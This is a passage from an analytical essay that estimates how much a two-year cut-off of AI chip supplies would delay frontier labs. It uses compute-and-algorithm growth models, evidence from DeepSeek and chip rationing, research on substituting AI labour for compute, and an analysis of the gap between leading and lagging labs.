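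The biggest training runs could therefore keep growing for a while after the lab's total compute had stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5 times a year, the 5 units would become about 22 after one year and about 50 after eighteen months, when no compute would be left for experiments. A lab could probably keep its largest models on schedule for a year this way, but it would have to cut experiments that improve later models.

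Inference is a larger reserve of compute. A lab that halved its inference could raise its research compute from 50 units to 75. If every lab did this and the elasticity of demand was 1, prices would double and revenue would stay the same. A lab that cut back alone would lose customers to its rivals. Some inference is now part of research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. In a cut-off, running those models would leave fewer chips for experiments.

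A rich lab could also bid for compute that other companies use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. These labs have probably increased their share since, so there may be less left to bid for.

Customers would not see the effect on new models immediately, because those released in the first months of a cut-off would mostly reflect work that labs had done before it. Denain and Wu allow a gap of one quarter when they compare research spending with released models, because labs use the compute several months before a release.

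### What labs short of chips did in 2025 and 2026

Most documented responses to chip shortages affected customers. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was out of GPUs and would release GPT-4.5 first to subscribers paying $200 a month. Those paying $20 waited about a week. The following month, OpenAI delayed free users' access to a popular image generator by several days and limited how many images paying users could make.

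OpenAI also rationed GPT-4.5 by price. It charged developers 30 times as much to send text to GPT-4.5 as to GPT-4o, an older and smaller model, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July. The company had warned at launch that it might withdraw the model, because serving one so large competed with building the next one.

Anthropic tried to move demand to quieter hours. From March 2026, according to CNAS, the company made users' five-hour allowances run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time but kept their weekly allowances the same. Computing time left unused at night can't be saved for the morning, so moving use to quieter hours frees some capacity at the peak without reducing the total that people can use.

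There is less evidence for longer delays. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI and others were holding back new features and models because of the compute shortage, but he did not name the models or say how long they had been delayed. No US lab appears to have said publicly that a lack of chips postponed a particular model by months. The evidence may be limited only because outsiders notice usage limits more easily than cancelled experiments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal conversations were about allocating compute, and that on every team, some people's productivity depended directly on how much compute they had.

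OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although it had usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT. A shortage of chips is probably not the main reason. Epoch AI notes that companies kept building data centers while training runs stopped growing, so the compute available for each run increased. This spare compute would be useful if chip supplies were cut off.

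These shortages all happened while the labs' compute was growing quickly, so they are better evidence about what labs cut first than about how much progress labs would lose if growth stopped.

### A model that links compute to time horizons

Converting lost compute into delay requires a measure of progress. One common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the longest time horizon on its mostly software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

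Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how that trend would change if compute grew more slowly. Their first equation is:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The product A × C is effective compute. A method that gets the same result with half the compute doubles A, which raises the time horizon as much as doubling training compute would. F can be almost any smooth function.

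The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which A rises, and E is the compute that labs use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster. When β is 1, a fixed amount of experimental compute adds the same absolute amount to A each year, so raising A by 10%, from 10 to 11, takes as long as doubling it from 1 to 2.

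Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, algorithms therefore grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments grow in step, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ was roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of time horizons.

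The model assumes that experiments are limited by compute and not by people, so it rules out AI systems making up for missing chips by doing research. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which human researchers matter, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, so the result changes little as long as the extra labour is human.

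### The test on Llama and Qwen, and the forecasts

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of time horizon against compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

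A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The line flattened among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little to make full use of the largest model's compute. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The estimate of γ is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

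The fit is encouraging because it covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families and some flattening remains. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive. It also tests only the first equation, because comparing models that share the same algorithms can't show whether research would slow down with fewer experiments. Most of the delay in a cut-off depends on that slowdown.

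The forecasts use OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The time horizon at 50% success then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. If γ also declines as models grow, as the flattening suggests it might, a one-week time horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two.

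These dates are now outdated. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Time horizons have also grown much faster than the model assumed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach one working month, about 167 hours, in autumn 2027.

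### What happens when compute stops growing

The proportional rule overstates the delay from the two-year cut-off, because researchers with a fixed number of chips would keep finding improvements, though more and more slowly. The rule implies that time horizons stop growing as soon as compute does, which would make the delay exactly two years. It describes the growth rate that algorithms settle at in the long run and leaves out the period of adjustment. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this period on the grounds that it takes only months when compute is growing fast, but it takes much longer when compute is frozen.

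Their second equation can show how slowly. If A starts at 1 and experimental compute stays fixed, the solution is:

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Here t is the number of years since deliveries stopped, and g is the rate at which algorithms were improving at that point. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, so g is ln 3.5, or about 1.25. If β is 1, algorithms become 1 + 1.25 × 2 = 3.5 times as efficient over the two-year cut-off, and their growth rate halves after nearly ten months and keeps falling. Without the shock, they would have become 3.5 × 3.5, or about 12, times as efficient over the same two years.

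In a normal year of the running example, compute triples and algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5, so effective compute grows by a factor of 10.5. Under the cut-off, effective compute grows only by a factor of 3.5 over two years, all of it from better algorithms. At the normal pace, labs would have achieved that growth in ln 3.5 ÷ ln 10.5 = 0.53 years, or a little over six months. The table also covers the two years after deliveries resume, assuming that compute then triples each year from its old level.

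| Months after the shock | Algorithms | Training compute | Months of normal progress achieved | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 times | unchanged | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 3.5 times | unchanged | 6 | 18 |
| 36 | 6 times | 3 times | 15 | 21 |
| 48 | 15 times | 9 times | 25 | 23 |

In the model, the delay keeps growing after the chips come back. Labs with much more compute would quickly have found the improvements that researchers worked out slowly during the cut-off, so the head start from finding them early is worth less and less. The delay gradually approaches two years, the same as the delay in hardware. Real researchers might keep more of their advantage if scarcity taught them something they would not have learned with plentiful chips.

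By the same method, if every lab loses ten percent of its compute, effective compute immediately falls to its level of about 16 days earlier. After two years, labs are only about six days behind where they would have been without the loss.

### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The six-month figure barely depends on how fast algorithms were improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, and both extremes give about six months when β is 1. Faster algorithmic progress lets labs achieve more during the cut-off, but it also raises the normal pace that the table compares them with. If training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the figure would be five and a half months.

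The value of β matters more. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, but they don't estimate β separately. The table below covers three values of β and different amounts of compute moved from inference to research. It assumes that a lab starts with an even split, moves the compute on the first day and divides it between training and experiments in the usual proportions.

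| Months of normal progress in the two-year cut-off | No inference moved | A quarter moved | Half moved | All moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| β = 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| β = 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Even a lab that stopped serving customers would achieve only about a year of normal progress in two years. Moving a quarter of inference computing power away from customers is more realistic and gains about two months. *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026 reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them, so even this smaller shift would mean turning away many paying customers.

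Chips already on their way would help by a similar amount. If they raised the running stock from 100 to 150 units during the first four months, labs would gain a little over three months of progress with β at 1. Attrition would reduce this gain by less than half a month over the cut-off at 3% a year, and by a little more than one month at 9%. Hiring could add about one month if staff kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year and researchers matter as much as Whitfill and colleagues' alternative version implies.

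A lab could make one model much stronger by concentrating its compute on final training runs near the end. If those runs took half of all research compute in the last six months instead of a tenth, the last one would be five times as large. That would be worth about eight months of normal progress, even after allowing for the lost experiments. But a lab can do this only once, and it could have done the same without a shock. The resulting model would probably also cost more to run, when customers were already short of inference.

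If we leave such a final push aside, chips in the pipeline could plausibly raise the stock by half while labs move a quarter of their inference compute to research. Labs would then make about 12 months of normal progress in two years without deliveries if β is 1. The delay would probably be 12 to 18 months when deliveries resumed, and it would grow somewhat afterwards. A war or a financial crash could make it longer.

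### Why time horizons have sped up without faster compute growth

Time horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months and about 10-fold if they double every 3.6 months, which is nearly twice as many doublings. Compute growth has not sped up to match. The proportional rule would have predicted steady progress, so either one of its constants has changed or it leaves out something important.

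Measurement problems probably explain only a small part of the difference. METR has changed its tasks since 2025 and warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. But in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time.

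The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models had passed this easier range before the recent acceleration, so correcting for the difference would, if anything, make the acceleration look more impressive.

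AI's performance may be improving more slowly on work inside the labs than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If internal work is the better guide to research, the seven-month trend may still describe progress reasonably well, at least for estimating delay.

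METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides separate evidence that research has sped up. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

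Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this is evidence against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. If compute strictly limited the speed of research, extra AI labour should have made little difference, yet progress doubled in speed without faster compute growth. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could become a bottleneck later. He also attributes part of the acceleration to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

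Anthropic and its competitors kept adding chips throughout the acceleration, so it doesn't show that labs could do without new ones. Suppose the acceleration came entirely from better algorithms. With compute still tripling each year, algorithms would have to improve about 37-fold a year for effective compute to grow at twice its old rate. Hardware's direct share of progress would then have fallen from about 47% to 23%. If labs could keep improving algorithms at that speed with a fixed stock of chips, the two-year cut-off would delay them by less than six months. If algorithmic progress slowed as the formula predicts with β at 1, the delay would be almost 19 months.

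An improvement of 37 times a year is much higher than the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, which is 10 times a year. At that lower rate, better algorithms would explain only about half of the acceleration. The rest might come from a higher γ, meaning that the same increase in effective compute now extends the time horizon further than it used to. In that case, hardware would be as important as before, and the cut-off would still yield about six months of normal progress.

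The same delay now means a larger loss of capability. When time horizons doubled every seven months, falling 18 months behind left models with about a sixth of the time horizon they would otherwise have had. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same delay leaves them with about a thirtieth.

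## Whether scarcity would produce algorithms that make up the loss

The estimated delay of 12 to 18 months assumes that researchers would look for better algorithms in much the same way during a cut-off as before it. Many people expect scarcity to make researchers more inventive, often citing the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They claim both that a shortage of chips turns research towards saving compute and that the savings would be large enough to replace the missing chips.

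On the old trend, effective compute would grow about 110-fold in two years. Without new chips, all of that growth would have to come from better algorithms, and the delay model predicts only a factor of 3.5 from them if β is 1. For the second claim to hold, researchers would have to be about 44 times as productive throughout the cut-off as the model assumes. If they were only twice as productive, labs would make about nine months of normal progress in the two years instead of the six the model predicts.

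### Scarcity and the direction of invention

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) adds an opposing force: inventors also like to improve whatever is plentiful, because more people will use the improvement. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Applied to chips, the long-run result in Acemoglu's model is:

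efficiency of chips ÷ efficiency of other inputs ∝ (quantity of chips ÷ quantity of other inputs)^(σ − 1)

If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of chips leads inventors to make chips more efficient. Suppose chips fall to a ninth of their trend level while everything else stays on trend. If σ is 0.5, chips become three times as efficient relative to other inputs, which still leaves their useful work at a third of its trend level. Efficiency rises ninefold, enough to make up the loss, only if σ is 0, meaning that no other input can substitute for chips at all. If σ is above 1, inventors work on making the other inputs more efficient instead.

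Walker Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) tested this theory by studying British cotton mills during the American Civil War. Most of the mills' cotton had come from the American South. When the war cut off that supply, they turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres. Hanlon found a surge in British patents for machines that clean and prepare cotton, the stages at which Indian fibre caused the most trouble. The price of Indian cotton relative to American then returned to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton had become much more plentiful relative to American, apparently because the new machines had made it more useful.

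This is strong evidence that a supply shock can redirect invention within a few years. It also gives reason to doubt the second claim, because British mills used less than half as much cotton in 1862 as in 1860, and their consumption had not recovered when the war ended in 1865.

AI labs would be in a worse position than the mills in two ways. First, the mills had a substitute to improve, while a worldwide supply cut would leave labs with little besides the chips they already owned. Second, AI researchers would have to test their ideas on the scarce chips, whereas an inventor could test a new carding machine with a few bales of cotton.

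### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

DeepSeek trained its V2, V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia designed for China after the United States restricted sales of the company's best chips in 2022. An H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as an H100, but it exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. If scarcity shaped DeepSeek's research, the clearest signs should be in how its models handle communication between chips. The table draws on DeepSeek's own technical reports.

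| Technique | Models | What it saves | Specific to the H800's weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention, which compresses a model's stored record of the text so far | V2, V3, R1 | 93% of that memory in V2, compared with DeepSeek's previous model | No |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token | V2, V3, R1 | Most of the arithmetic: V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time | No |
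| A limit on how many devices or servers each token can visit | V2, V3 | Traffic between chips | Largely |
| Scheduling that overlaps communication with calculation | V3 | Waiting time, which could otherwise have matched calculation time | Largely |
| 8-bit arithmetic for most calculations | V3 | Up to half the time and memory of the usual 16-bit steps | No |
| Reinforcement learning that compares a group of answers with each other | R1 | A second model to judge the answers, often as large as the first | No |

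Only two of these techniques mainly address the H800's slow connections, and they recover performance that an H100 would not have lost to the same extent. They also use computing capacity, since V3 reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication. The other techniques would save money on any hardware, and Google had published large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, when it had plenty of chips.

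DeepSeek's V2 cost 42.5% less to train per token than its previous large model, a saving that would be worth just under three months of normal progress in the delay model. V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a few months earlier, took about 31 million GPU-hours and scored lower on many benchmarks. That elevenfold difference would be worth about a year of normal progress. But the comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency gain, because Meta deliberately chose a simpler design over a mixture-of-experts design to make training more reliable.

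Efficiency was also improving quickly at labs that had more chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that training costs for a given capability were falling about fourfold a year. He put DeepSeek's V3 somewhat behind the best American models of the previous year, so it would have been on trend if it cost about eight times less to train than those models. Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls and had a reason to play down a competitor, but his point about the trend is hard to dismiss. The controls may have led DeepSeek to work harder on efficiency, but nobody can observe what it would have done without them.

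DeepSeek also had access to a substantial number of chips. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the versions weakened for China. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips. DeepSeek's report says that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, but many people left this out when they repeated the figure.

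DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their model designs and their use of data were each about half as efficient. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. That December, DeepSeek said in its V3.2 report that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had used less training compute, and that the company planned to use more.

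DeepSeek's record therefore partly supports the first claim. It is poor evidence for the second, because the lab had tens of thousands of chips and still stayed several months behind competitors with more, and its leaders kept asking for chips.

### How much compute it takes to invent an algorithm

If useful inventions needed only a few chips, a frozen stock would hardly slow research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests whether they do by examining 36 innovations used in two successful models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The developers had used these innovations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

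Many of the 36 innovations took very little computation to develop. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, using about 4 × 10^19 operations, and trained each model on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the innovations needed almost no total computation because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which splits a model's parameters and other training values across GPUs so that each stores only a part, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

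Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half fit within the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half fit within the capacity of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These caps are far harsher than the two-year cut-off. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation, leaving out those that need almost no computation, will take 10^24 operations. That is about 80 H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak speed. OpenAI had at least 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it used 45% of them for experiments, it could run the experiments for about 9,000 such innovations a year without buying another chip.

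That figure is much too high, because Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers reported. The papers omit most failed attempts, and many leave out later checks that an idea still helps in a much larger model. If a successful innovation actually took 100 times the reported compute, OpenAI's compute would support 90 a year instead of 9,000. Requirements are also rising: among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through a two-year cut-off, a fixed stock of hardware could support less than a sixth as many innovations a year by the end.

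Barnett's sample also excludes the closed labs, which work at the largest scales, and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. But the researchers in the sample mostly had no reason to economise on compute. Under a real cap, they would presumably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

### Why an algorithm's value depends on scale

An idea can take little compute to find and still need a lot of compute before it helps much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from a well-known estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the improvements responsible. They ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance.

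The improvements explained very little of the total gain. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested the improvements jointly, the gain was only 7.9-fold, because some of them overlapped. Adding generous estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the combined gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

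Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the gain from switching to the Transformer design grew with scale. Before 2017, most language models used a design called an LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. Replacing it with a Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a better one. They extrapolated a 352-fold reduction at 2023 compute budgets. A second change, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave models more training text relative to their size and cut compute by another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. The reconstructed gains total 3,360-fold, still a factor of 6.5 below the original estimate.

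The study extrapolates very far from small experiments. Its largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the compute budgets of 2023 were around a million times as large as the smallest ones used to fit the trend. A small error in how fast LSTMs improve with scale would change the 352 a lot, although the two changes still explain most of the reconstructed gains when the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers is 25% larger or smaller. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better. The study stops in 2023 and doesn't cover reasoning models or reinforcement learning.

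The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Barnett measured the compute needed to invent an algorithm, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from using it. The Transformer took little compute to invent by Barnett's measure, and it accounts for most of the gains in the other study, but only because developers kept training larger models. Barnett expects progress to continue under tight compute caps, while Gundlach and colleagues think such limits could slow it substantially. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an idea whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a lab without much compute might discard it.

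The effect of the cut-off depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute continuing to grow. Labs would keep their existing benefits of scale and could still test ideas at the largest size they had reached, but they would no longer gain the extra efficiency that existing algorithms deliver as models get bigger. If that effect had been supplying half of measured algorithmic progress, in logarithms, the cut-off would yield about four months of normal progress instead of six.

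### Whether AI researchers could replace the missing chips

AI systems now do much of the research at leading labs, and they would keep improving even if chip supply were cut. If enough AI labour could replace experiments, labs might need far fewer chips to make the same progress.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution again, this time between compute and labour inside research. A common formula is:

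research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Even unlimited labour can then raise research output by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the example of ρ = −0.2, where the limit is about 30. The table applies such limits to the two-year cut-off, assuming unlimited AI labour arrives on the first day and β is 1.

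| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Greatest possible speed-up of research | Months of normal progress in the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 9 |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 32 times | 22 |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 37 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The answer changes completely between σ values of 0.5 and 0.9, and the available data don't establish whether the true value lies in that range, or where. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the labs used more of it per employee, and the strength of that response gives an estimate of 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute. But researchers may need larger experiments as the best models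 grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both results come from only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest that research used several times as much compute as final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, the error could distort both estimates, especially the second.

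The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases, and further research might improve those methods. If experiments can stay small, better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them every year. That advantage disappears if experiments must grow with the models.

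Related studies examine whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips. They hold compute fixed for simplicity, but a supply cut would impose the same condition in reality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found such an acceleration in 49% of simulations. It requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and to become more efficient to run quickly enough, and the second condition is more likely to fail. The share of simulations that accelerate rises from 0% when efficiency improves slowly to 85% when it improves fast. Existing measurements don't narrow this down much. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

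Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute for their experiments. The 49% is therefore probably too high for a case where chip supplies are cut off, because both uses would have to share the same chips. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the whole debate is based on unreliable data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could settle part of it by giving teams randomly different amounts of labour and compute, or more cheaply by asking managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either.

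*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence that AI can save experimental compute. It gave models and human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half the compute, a gain of 2.3 times, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37). If all of a lab's research became 2.3 times as efficient, the cut-off would yield nearly ten months of normal progress instead of six.

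This gain has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A multiplier that started at 1 and kept doubling at that rate would average about 46 over the two years, just enough to replace the missing chips. That seems unlikely. The models' final scores show no such acceleration and have doubled only about every 14.6 months. Each attempt could use at most 40 H100-hours, so the test is weak evidence about experiments on thousands of chips. Choosing experiments well also saves only the compute that researchers would otherwise have wasted.

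Cunningham and colleagues describe another test in which extra AI labour soon stopped helping. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed and kept finding improvements for longer.

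On this evidence, it seems plausible that research productivity would double or triple during a cut-off, which would raise the six months to between nine and eleven. The delay would shrink by less, because labs with a normal supply of chips would have had the same AI researchers and could have run many more of them.

### What research on a fixed stock of chips would find

Past algorithms may have worked best at large scale partly because researchers expected compute to keep growing. A lab that expects ten times as many chips in two years has little reason to perfect methods for its current ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a long compute constraint, researchers, or AI systems doing research, would look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs. Academic labs already do so to some extent. This would be induced innovation of the kind Hanlon found, but the idea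 is so far only an argument, and nobody has measured how large the gains would be.

They illustrate the pessimistic case with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so if T stops growing, capability stops at T². The usual assumption, that capability is A × T, has no such ceiling. Real progress is presumably somewhere in between, and redirected research would move it closer to A × T.

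Algorithms that researchers found during a shortage would help most with models no larger than those labs could already train. Some might lose their advantage once deliveries resumed and models began to grow again, since many tricks that improve a small model do little for a large one. Labs would then have to repeat part of the research at the new scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that testing how gains depend on scale would require frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute, and that too few existed to attempt it.

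## How the gap between leading and lagging labs would change

A supply cut could delay every lab by a year or more without changing their ranking. It could also let a few labs pull far ahead, because some would find replacement chips much more easily than others.

The simplest way to measure the gap between two labs is to compare their compute. Another way is to count the months since the leader first had models as good as the laggard's best. The laggard's ability to catch up is harder to measure, since it depends on how much compute the lab could put into one large training run, how much it knows about the leader's methods, and how soon it could get more chips.

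A lab can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet GPT-5 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Both compute estimates are speculative.

### A lab with a quarter of the leader's compute

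Suppose a lab has a quarter of the leader's compute and both labs triple their compute every year. The lagging lab will reach the leader's present amount in ln 4 ÷ ln 3 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months, but it will never reach that amount if neither lab receives any more chips.

The leader's present models are easier to match because algorithms also improve. If the lagging lab can use all of the leader's methods, it needs a fourfold increase in effective compute, which takes about 7 months with normal deliveries. With hardware frozen and algorithms still improving 3.5-fold a year, it takes ln 4 ÷ ln 3.5 = 1.11 years, or about 13 months.

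Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since labs would have no new chips for experiments. In the delay model, algorithms take 29 months to become four times as efficient if β is 1, 19 months if β is 0.5, and six years if β is 2. In the two-year cut-off with β at 1, the lab would catch up in only about 25 months, because deliveries would resume just before then.

These figures assume that the leader's methods reach the laggard immediately. At the other extreme, each lab relies entirely on its own research. If deliveries are normal, the laggard then repeats the leader's history 15 months later, making the same algorithmic discoveries. Its algorithms are 3.5^1.26 = 4.9 times less efficient than the leader's, so its effective compute is about 19 times smaller.

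| Time needed to match the leader's present models | Lab can use the leader's methods | Each lab relies on its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries continue | 7 months | 15 months |
| Hardware frozen, algorithms still improve 3.5-fold a year | 13 months | 28 months |
| Hardware frozen, algorithms slow down (β = 1) | 29 months | nearly 15 years |

A chip cut-off is unlikely to last the 15 years in the last figure, so a lab without access to outside ideas would probably not catch up until chips returned. Real labs are somewhere between the two columns, because some ideas spread when researchers publish papers and change jobs.

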